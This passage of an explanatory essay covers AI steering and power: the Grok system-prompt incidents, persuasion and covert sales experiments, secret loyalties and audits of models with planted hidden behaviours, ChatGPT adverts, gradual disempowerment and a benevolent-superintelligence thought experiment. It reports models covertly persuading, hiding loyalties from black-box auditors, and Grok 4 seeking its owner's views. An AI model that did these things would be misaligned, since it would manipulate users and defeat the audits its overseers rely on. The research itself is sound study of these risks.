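Musk gave different explanations. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post that appears in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. All of these explanations may be partly right, but outsiders could not test them.

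In the same month, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's views before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. If this account is right, nobody had told Grok to agree with its owner. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis".

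### What a subtler change would look like

People caught the May and July changes within hours because the replies were bizarre and public. An instruction to say slightly more about the costs of a new tax than about its benefits would not produce bizarre replies.

Suppose an assistant recommends each of two shoe brands half the time, and somebody changes its instructions so that it recommends one of them 55 percent of the time. A researcher would need to ask for a recommendation about 1,600 times before the change and 1,600 times after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A program could do that in an afternoon, but only if the researcher had thought to test shoe brands before the change. Someone who buys one pair a year would see too few recommendations to detect it.

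The Grok incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often companies steer their assistants subtly, because they are a sample of the steering that people could notice. They are also not evidence that subtle steering is common, since a company that did it would need its staff to keep quiet and could lose customers who found out. Most people can easily switch to another assistant, but that protects them only if they learn that they have a reason to switch.

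### Influence that people miss

Experiments can measure this kind of influence because the researchers know what they told the model to do. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, reports an early experiment in which about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set to favour one side. People who used it wrote more in favour of that side and moved towards it in a survey afterwards. The researchers thought the shift was probably temporary and no bigger than the shifts ordinary advertising causes.

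In later, similar experiments on other social issues, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found that participants moved towards the assistant's position even when the researchers had warned them about its bias.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested warnings in a shopping task. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be sponsored 20 percent of the time. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured.

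| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot has instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

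The last column counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. That share was about 41 points above the 20 percent expected by chance with the openly enthusiastic chatbot, and about 21 points above it with the secretive one. A company that wanted to avoid detection could therefore have kept about half of the effect.

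The chatbots' success was more closely linked to playing down the other books, with caveats or flat descriptions, than to praising the sponsored ones. A shopper who knows nothing about a book is unlikely to notice that its description could have been warmer.

The shoppers may not have lost much. When offered a dollar in place of the book, those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else. After shoppers were told about the persuasion, the share who kept their books fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. But a disappointing novel costs only about $7, and the same technique could be used to sell pensions, where a bad choice could cost far more. The experiment also covered only one shopping session, so it can't show whether regular customers would become more trusting or more suspicious.

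### Persuasion in plain view

The largest experiments on AI and opinion have tested open argument, in which people can read what the model claims and reply to it. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

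*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that both teams attributed the effect mainly to facts and evidence. Hackenburg's team found that tailoring arguments to the individual added little, although an earlier study by Sandra Matz and colleagues found that it helped considerably. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

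Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, several of them from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for an assigned position, and rated the policy again. The table compares the change in these ratings with the change among people who chatted about something neutral.

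| Who argued | Average shift towards the assigned position |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI beat the debaters even after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

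The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' speed and cut its messages to their length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The more factual claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

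In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A chat with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and a chat with the AI raised it by 21 pence.

The effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy experiments, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The conversations were unusual, because paid volunteers typically spent 14 minutes discussing a policy with a stranger. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe gives it much less opportunity to change her politics. But she may use it every day for years, and nobody has yet tested whether small effects add up.

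Most of this is persuasion, not manipulation, since participants could see the arguments and answer them. But nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and deceit counts as interference even when the victim can read every word. Readers who can't identify the false claims depend on the developer to keep the model accurate.

Developers could also gain power without hiding anything in an answer. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides in a campaign rely on the same few models, a developer can favor one side by deciding which positions its model will argue for. A campaign would know if the model refused to defend its cause, but voters wouldn't.

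### A model that secretly serves someone

A secret loyalty is a model's hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or group while otherwise appearing to behave normally. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that such loyalties could help a small group seize power. The danger comes from how widely people use the same model. If ministries, banks, newspapers and voters all consult it, a slight preference for one politician could help him with all of them at once, even though each answer looked reasonable.

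There is no public evidence that any assistant in general use has a secret loyalty. Musk's trouble with Grok suggests that even an owner can struggle to make a model behave exactly as he wants. But he was trying to change its behaviour across millions of unpredictable public exchanges, and a loyalty that mattered only in a few situations might be easier to hide.

Researchers have tested whether auditors can find hidden tendencies in AI models by planting them on purpose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country, and further training had made the model less likely to disclose it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, the guesses included the right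 answer in 35.5 percent of attempts. With the best additional tool, which used another model to produce many varied prompts, they did so in 58 percent.

The investigator easily found behaviours that appeared in ordinary answers. It identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, but the investigator was a small model, and a more capable one might do better.

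In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model missed its secret loyalty when they did not already know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did.

In a 2025 exercise led by Anthropic's Samuel Marks, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The three teams that could examine its inner workings and training data found it, and the one that could only talk to the model did not. Users and journalists can normally only talk to a commercial assistant, so if they find nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that it has no hidden loyalty. Better evidence requires the developer to give auditors more access, and unless the law requires this, users are relying on the developer's goodwill.

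### Adverts in ChatGPT

Commercial influence has been more open. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October it was offering them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company says over 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. The adverts appear only on ChatGPT's free plan and Go, a cheap subscription.

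OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts "do not influence the answers" and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate. It chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and her responses to earlier adverts. Advertisers don't see her chats. OpenAI said it would not show adverts to users it believes are under 18, or near subjects such as health and politics. People on the free plan can turn adverts off if they accept fewer messages a day.

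This is much milder than the practice Salvi and colleagues tested, in which the model itself did the selling. But the boundary has become harder to see. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes how the first adverts came in a shaded box with "sponsored" in plain view at the top, while the latest have no box and a small label off to one side. OpenAI replied that "people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad". In September it began testing business-sponsored agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, and it says it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach users.

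OpenAI has a financial reason to go further. Its advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August, less than a dollar per weekly user. The company also has a reason to hold back, because people who stopped trusting ChatGPT's recommendations might stop asking for them.

Users can't check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* objects that users have no access to the training that might favour one product over another. Researchers could put the same shopping questions to accounts that carry adverts and to accounts on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, which don't, and compare the answers. A difference would be suspicious, though it could also arise because the plans run different models. If the answers matched, both sets could still favour the same products.

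### What companies have to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It also requires companies to mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes, and the European Commission published guidance on these duties in November. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) observes that such a label tells people how content was made, but not whether it is true or who stands behind it. ChatGPT users already know that they are talking to a machine, but they can't see whether somebody has steered it toward one answer.

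Another part of the Act bans AI systems that use deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban might cover an assistant that secretly steered patients away from a treatment, but probably not one that steered runners towards a more expensive shoe. Ordinary consumer law may cover the second case. British regulators said in 2026 that their existing rules on fair and accurate claims apply whether a person or an AI makes the claim, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI In Advertising*. But no one can enforce those rules until somebody notices the steering.

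PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that the US Federal Trade Commission asked in July for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions. Rules against political bias could restrain a company that slanted its AI's answers. They could also give the government influence over those answers, because officials would have to decide what counts as neutral.

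Salvi and colleagues conclude from their labelling experiment that disclosure is necessary but far from sufficient. They suggest requiring companies to keep the system that recommends products separate from the one that sells them, limiting the persuasive techniques that shopping assistants may use, and having independent auditors examine the assistants' standing instructions. An auditor who could read every instruction that reached the model, including those from old code, might have found Grok's before its users did.

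## Gradual disempowerment: a society that no longer depends on people

Somebody wrote the instructions that distorted Grok's answers, but people could lose control of their society without anyone giving an instruction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI replaces people at work, in government and in cultural life. They define gradual disempowerment as humanity's step-by-step loss of influence over the economy, culture and the state, and think it could become permanent and might even end in human extinction. No experiment can test this claim, so its strength depends on each step of the argument.

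### Why institutions serve people at all

Economies, cultures and governments give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The systems also need people to run them, so they work badly if they neglect people too much. The second reason may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that runs without people.

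Someone in a rich city can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and because she earns money herself. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of it for over a century. The economy serves consumers, without anyone having to design it that way, because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

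If AI can do people's work more cheaply, people's influence as both workers and customers weakens. A union can't win a strike if the employer can quickly replace its members, and people with no income can't pressure a company by boycotting it. Where markets or governments already reward conduct that harms people, AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. These systems can also damage one another, since money buys political influence and politics affects who makes money. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and some might be unable to get food.

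Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of this argument. Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on oil income or similar revenue a rentier state, and Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that these governments become more independent of their citizens. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil money pays for extensive public services, but people have little say in government. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, claim that most citizens of rentier states, including these two, live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The two countries illustrate the argument better than poor countries would, because they show that people can live comfortably and still have little influence.

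Norway fits this pattern less well. It grew rich on oil but stayed democratic, probably because its democracy was older than its oil industry. This suggests established institutions can survive for decades after a government stops depending so heavily on its citizens' taxes. But Norwegians still staff the ministries, the army and the hospitals, so Norway tests only part of the claim.

### Economy, culture and state

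Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the thinking around them. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know which sum to do. AI could eventually do both the tasks and the thinking. Companies would then have less reason to train people for jobs they expected to automate, and students would avoid those careers, which would speed up the replacement.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending directs 70 of them. After decades of automation, it produces 1,000 units and people's spending directs 150. People are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 70 percent to 15 percent, and much of the rest goes into data centres and other things that AI systems use. This disempowerment is relative, and it would look like success in the usual economic statistics.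 It becomes absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

The argument about culture is that ideas used to need people to survive. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if the communities that held it did not survive. A mild example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could later imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Culture is the hardest of the three systems to assess, because people's idea of a good culture comes partly from the culture they live in.

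Governments need taxpayers, soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. An officer might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes his cousin. The Zhengzhou health codes showed how software can reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs, and automated policing could reduce it much further. AI could also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens couldn't use them without its help. Elections might continue while politicians chose between options that AI had prepared.

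### One loop through all three

In a hypothetical country, taxes on wages bring in 60 percent of the government's revenue, and taxes on AI companies bring in 5 percent. An insurer replaces most of its claims staff with AI, its rivals follow, and over fifteen years other industries do the same. Wage taxes fall to 25 percent of revenue, and taxes on AI companies rise to 45 percent.

The companies then ask to automate medical and legal decisions that the law reserves for professionals. The finance minister agrees, because she can't risk the companies moving abroad and a strike by the remaining professionals would do less damage than it once would have. She introduces a monthly allowance for people who lose their jobs. It keeps them out of poverty, but they now depend on the state for income instead of funding it through their taxes. A later government could threaten to stop paying people who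 protest.

People on the allowance have more free time and fewer colleagues, so they spend more of the day with AI companions and AI-written news, which the same companies supply. They get used to AI doctors and begin to think of a human doctor as a luxury. The next proposal to automate something meets less opposition, and the companies earn more from it, which gives them more to spend on lobbying.

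Kulveit and colleagues warn that the allowance uses the state to repair the economy just as the state has less reason to listen to citizens. They call this shifting the burden.

The loop could still break at several points. Voters might elect a government that taxes AI wherever people use it, or patients might complain about their AI doctors. The loop continues only if each round of automation weakens existing opposition more than it provokes new opposition. Kulveit and colleagues explain how that could happen but do not estimate how likely it is.

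### Why nobody has to plan it

Gradual disempowerment can happen even when every program does exactly what its user asks. The insurer wanted cheaper claims, the minister wanted revenue, and the unemployed wanted company. No machine needs to have its own aims, deceive its makers and seize power, as in the more familiar stories of AI disaster. Making AI more obedient would not solve the problem, because people hand work over more readily to an obedient system.

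Competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back from replacing people with AI. If one insurer pays staff £30 to settle a claim and its rivals pay £3 for AI to do it, the first must charge more and will lose customers. Its managers may regret dismissing people and still be right that the company can't survive otherwise. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. They expect the same in the armed forces, since a country that gave up military AI would be weaker than rivals that kept it. The result would be a country whose direction none of its people chose.

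People can miss these changes even if nobody hides them. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that governments respond to visible crises and neglect slow changes. Each crisis also takes money and analysts away from the offices that might have studied the slow changes. This is plausible, and it happens without AI. Sahoo's simulations put the point of no return 15 to 20 years away, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards, but these numbers come from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about the real world.

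### A switch nobody can afford to use

Governments could keep the legal power to switch AI off but be unable to use it. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies run on AI, and a shutdown would cost £2 billion a day until staff restored service by other means. In the first year, experienced staff could restore service in three days, so a shutdown would cost £6 billion. Fifteen years later, those people have retired, the old software no longer works, and rebuilding would take 300 days, so a shutdown would cost £600 billion.

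A whole country, like a single user, finds it hard to leave the systems it depends on. The companies that run these systems know that the government won't shut the systems down, so the threat of a shutdown no longer restrains the companies. The government still has the legal power to do it, but in republican terms that power no longer works as a check.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to the electricity grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm. But people still have some control over the grid, because engineers can replace it one part at a time and regulators can overrule its owners. The ability to replace or correct individual systems may therefore matter more than the ability to shut everything off at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment,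 because people may still have effective decision rights, alternatives and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss is permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it, and they might not find that out until they try.

### When AI's gain is people's loss

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, shows that whether people lose power when AI gains it depends on the kind of power. "Power over" someone is the ability to get her to do things she otherwise wouldn't. If it is illegitimate, one party's gain is always the other's loss. A basketball coach, however, doesn't disempower his players, because they have agreed to his power over them and it helps them. "Power to" is the ability to do things, and several people can gain it at once. A researcher who cures cancer can do more with the money she earns, and her patients can do more because they are well.

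Bales separates three ways people could lose. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a good life. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation. One can happen without another. In one of his examples, people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. Those people are not incapacitated, but they are disenfranchised because they have no say in most of what happens.

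Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power and sets the gradual route aside. He concludes that a seizure would radically disempower people only under strong assumptions, and he finds the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. For example, some AI systems would need to have long-term, large-scale goals that people don't control. The gradual route doesn't require a system that seeks power, and applying Bales's distinction to it suggests five other conditions.

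1. AI can do most valuable work more cheaply than people can, including much of the work of managing and governing.
2. People do not regain, through ownership or legal rights, the bargaining power they lose as workers.
3. AI systems or their owners gain things that are scarce. Land is scarce, and so is the final say over a decision, but medical knowledge is not.
4. Whoever directs the AI does not have to answer to everyone else.
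5. People can't reverse the change when they see its results.

If the second condition fails, a population that owned the AI companies could live on dividends and still be in charge. If the third fails because AI mainly makes medicine and energy cheaper, people's power to do things grows along with AI's. Disenfranchisement follows most directly from the gradual scenario, since AI makes decisions that people used to make. Incapacitation follows only from the absolute version of the scenario. Domination in the strict sense requires a dominator, who might be an owner or an official. If nobody directs the AI, structural domination is the better term.

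Bales also differs from Kulveit and colleagues on what would follow if people were no longer useful. Bales argues that AI would have less reason to control people if it had no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then be in the most danger, because their main protection was that others needed them.

### How far the world of 2026 is from this

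Some large companies say that AI lets them employ fewer people. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, notes that Amazon's chief executive said in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce in the coming years. Salesforce, a business software company, said AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service. In March 2026 Siemens told a US Senate subcommittee that industrial AI could help with a shortage of factory workers. These changes are far from a society that no longer depends on people. Rohde accepts that such examples don't prove that AI is replacing workers one for one, and a company that wants to cut costs has a reason to present the cuts as modernisation. The statements also don't show how many decisions AI makes without a person's approval, which would be a better sign of lost influence.

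The evidence on young workers is more worrying. In a 2025 study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. This fits the prediction that companies will stop investing in people they expect to replace. Irwin and colleagues cite the study for a 16 percent rise in unemployment in such jobs, but the study found a relative fall in employment, and some of the young people missing from these jobs may have found other work. The scenario also requires a large fall in workers' total earnings. The US economy lost 92,000 jobs in February 2026, according to official figures that Rohde cites, but unemployment was 4.4 percent, which is low by historical standards.

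AI companies' own work comes closest to the scenario. According to Rohde, Anthropic has reported that AI wrote about 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, its programming tool. This self-reported figure covers only coding, which is one part of AI research. It doesn't show who chose the goals, checked the results or decided what to release. Rohde also reviews studies of AI-written code, which found that people still had to do a lot of checking. As long as people can reject what the AI produces, they keep much of their influence over the research.

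Automating AI research would remove few jobs directly, but faster research could produce systems that replace people in many other jobs. The first two indicators might then change much faster than they have so far. That possibility is a reason to keep watching them, but it isn't evidence that they will speed up.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that people would be unlikely to give up control with so little resistance. He objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback loops that make matters worse and leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it. He attributes this omission to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts.

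Jedlička describes several ways society could change the course of AI. How people interpret events can affect the events themselves. If enough customers believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may organise before it does. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička imagines lasting conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and radicals who want to stop it.

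Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies. These differences may last, because early choices can be hard to reverse, as with the width of railway tracks. He therefore finds a "global and permanent" loss of influence unlikely.

His own concept is the social singularity, the point at which society's reaction to an expected breakthrough in AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before the breakthrough, or prevent it. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because so many people believed it.

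Jedlička is right that *Gradual Disempowerment* gives resistance too small a role. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process, but answer that each weakened system makes the others harder to defend, and that automated police could predict and suppress unrest. They treat protest mainly as something that fails, although online critics in Suzhou got a scoring scheme withdrawn in three days.

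His historical examples are better evidence that people resist new technology than that they succeed. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. British workers later gained a great deal through unions and the vote, but factories needed them throughout. The striking writers could stop production because studios still needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore reply that resistance works as long as others depend on the people resisting, and that a revolt might achieve nothing once production and policing are automated.

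They can also reply that countries which protect human influence might fall behind those that don't, leaving the most powerful economies with the most disempowered populations. That is less convincing, because a country doesn't need the largest economy to keep its elections, only enough wealth and security that others can't easily coerce it.

Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly erupted, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the order it opposed. The two sides differ mainly over whether serious opposition would form while people still had the means to make it effective, and neither side has good evidence about that.

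### Does the power go to AI or to companies?

Other critics think it is wrong to describe humanity as the loser and AI as the winner. When an insurer replaces its staff, its shareholders gain and the staff lose. Muldoon and Raekstad blame Uber's owners and managers for what its software does to drivers, and they could make the same argument here. Jedlička describes a "tech-industrial complex" of a few corporations, their investors and government agencies that controls leading AI research and influences lawmakers. On this view, gradual disempowerment is a familiar transfer of power from workers to owners, and calling it a drift excuses the people who benefit. The remedies would also be familiar, such as competition law, unions and wider ownership.

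This describes 2026 better than the idea that AI itself is gaining power. Companies decide what to automate, and in the invented country a minister agreed to their request. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a few people may gain a great deal of power, but they argue that much of it could also pass to AI systems. The systems' work would be too fast and complex for an owner to follow, and an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would lose business to owners who didn't. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

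Both sides could be right about different periods. As long as a board can rehire people without bankrupting the company, the board holds the power. If rehiring them would bankrupt the company, the owners are subject to competition too, much as Marx thought. They would still be far better off than the people they had dismissed, and a law that bound every company equally could free all the owners from this competitive pressure. Owners who lobby against such a law can't blame competition for what they do.

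### Fallbacks, skills, measures and taxes

Fallback systems most directly address the problem of an off switch that is too expensive to use. In the earlier example, suppose hospitals, banks and power companies practised working without AI often enough to restore service in 10 days. A shutdown would then cost £20 billion instead of £600 billion, so the government's threat would be believable again. If the staff and drills cost £1 billion a year, they would be cheap insurance for a country. But a single hospital would see little benefit from paying its share each year, so the law would have to require all these organisations to run the drills. A second AI supplier would cost less and would protect customers against one company, but they would still depend on AI.

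Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that work on long-term problems. He also wants people to deliberate on some important decisions even when AI would be faster, because they lose the ability to govern if they never practise. This deliberate inefficiency seems reasonable for declaring war or writing criminal law, but excessive for routine tasks such as scheduling bin collections.

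A fallback works only if people still know how to do the work. Rohde describes how companies lose these people. AI produces plausible work, managers conclude that it has replaced the underlying skill, and they stop hiring juniors. Years later the experienced staff leave, and nobody understands the system well enough to repair it. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about productivity today, but it shows how badly people can misjudge a tool's effect on their work. Rohde relies on other people's studies, mostly of software, and argues by analogy that other professions will follow the same path.

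Requiring a person to approve each decision wouldn't preserve these skills if she approved everything. The Amsterdam court dismissed Uber's human reviews as symbolic for a similar reason. To keep the skills, the reviewer would need to do the whole job herself from time to time, and somebody would have to train her replacement. The same concern about people who stop exercising their own judgement appears in the study of Claude users.

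Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how much influence people have. Their suggested measures include AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes. Such figures could show people's influence declining even while GDP grows. They also suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, which is a poor guide because laws were hard to read long before AI. It would be more useful to record how often challenges to automated decisions succeed and how long an organisation can keep working with its AI switched off.

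Taxes on AI use could replace some of the revenue that governments lose when wages fall. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP:

maximum = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε reflects how much the taxable labour base shrinks when taxed. If ε is 0.5 and capital receives 40 percent of income, the maximum is about 46 percent of GDP. If capital receives 90 percent, the maximum is under 10 percent.

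One proposal is a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models process and companies already use for billing. At a 10 percent rate, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents. The country where the customer used the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. Cloud providers would check the reported token counts, but checking is harder when a business runs a model on its own computers.

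Irwin and colleagues' proposal would tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. But when a company buys AI to replace its staff, that purchase is exempt, so the tax would miss much of the AI use that displaces workers.

Irwin and colleagues recognise that a tax that did raise a lot of money could also bring back the problem of the rentier state, because a government that lived on AI revenue would need its citizens less. They therefore urge governments to act before losing the incentive to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues regard taxes and limits on AI as stopgaps, because companies and countries can profit by avoiding them. People's security would also depend on who controlled the money. A payment that each citizen could claim in court would be more secure than an allowance that a minister could withdraw, although a later parliament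 could still repeal the right to it.

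## The benevolent superintelligence: power that is never used

People who live on an allowance that a minister could withdraw have reason to care what the minister intends. Suppose instead that a single AI system held such power and would never misuse it. The system is far more capable than any person or government, and it runs the farms, power stations, hospitals and banks everyone depends on. It has its own aims and could stop almost anyone from doing almost anything. But it wishes people well, and in forty years it has never acted against anyone's interests. When a woman leaves her job, moves to the coast and starts publishing attacks on the system, it still keeps her lights on and delivers her groceries.

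Nobody has built such a system, but the case is useful because it removes the low pay, hidden adverts and false red codes of the earlier cases and leaves only the power. If these people still lack freedom, good treatment isn't enough to make infrastructure safe to depend on.

### Sparrow's argument about pets

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers had control, people would survive only if the computers tolerated them. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets."

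Researchers who took such warnings seriously mostly tried to ensure that a superintelligence would go on caring about human interests, which they call the Friendly AI problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues from four premises that solving the Friendly AI problem would still leave people unfree.

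1. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices whenever it wanted, and they could not stop it.
2. An agent with that capacity dominates them, whether or not it ever interferes.
3. People under domination are not free.
4. Making the system friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it could do.
5. So people who lived with a friendly superintelligence would not be free.

The second and third premises are Pettit's, and the example of the kind master illustrates both. Sparrow writes that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". A dog may have the run of the house, but only because its owner allows it.

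Sparrow considers whether friendliness might limit the system's power. A friendly system might interfere only when that served people's interests, but so might a benevolent dictator, and people under a dictator aren't free. It might also ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as civil servants are supposed to. Sparrow sees some merit in this suggestion, but he holds that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". By this he means both that rulers must justify what they do in terms citizens accept and that citizens who are not convinced must be able to stop them, in the last resort by overthrowing them. A superintelligence could listen patiently to every argument, and people could still be unable to stop it.

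Sparrow borrows the first premise from the writers he criticises, who worry about friendliness because they think a superintelligence would outwit any attempt to restrain it. His argument is therefore fair against them, but only as strong as their assumption. Intelligence is not the same as power. If people could keep a superintelligence from controlling farms and power stations, they might get its advice without making it their master. In the thought experiment, they have already given it that control.

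Sparrow also expects people to pander to the machine, as cats and dogs please their owners to be fed. Pandering would make sense if people doubted the machine's goodwill. But the woman on the coast gains nothing by flattery and loses nothing by her attacks, so the objection to her position has to rest on her standing.

The word "pet" suggests both inferiority and dependence on someone else's will, but one can exist without the other. Niko Kolodny thinks inferiority is the more serious wrong. According to Pettit, Kolodny holds that only natural persons can subordinate one another, and only if the people involved register the difference in power. Pettit infers that the stronger party could end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its advantage. On the view Pettit attributes to Kolodny, the system subordinates nobody, because it isn't a natural person. Sparrow's conclusion therefore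 depends on Pettit's account of what is wrong with having a master. Someone who only feels that a pet's life is undignified may not have to accept that conclusion.

### Should research stop?

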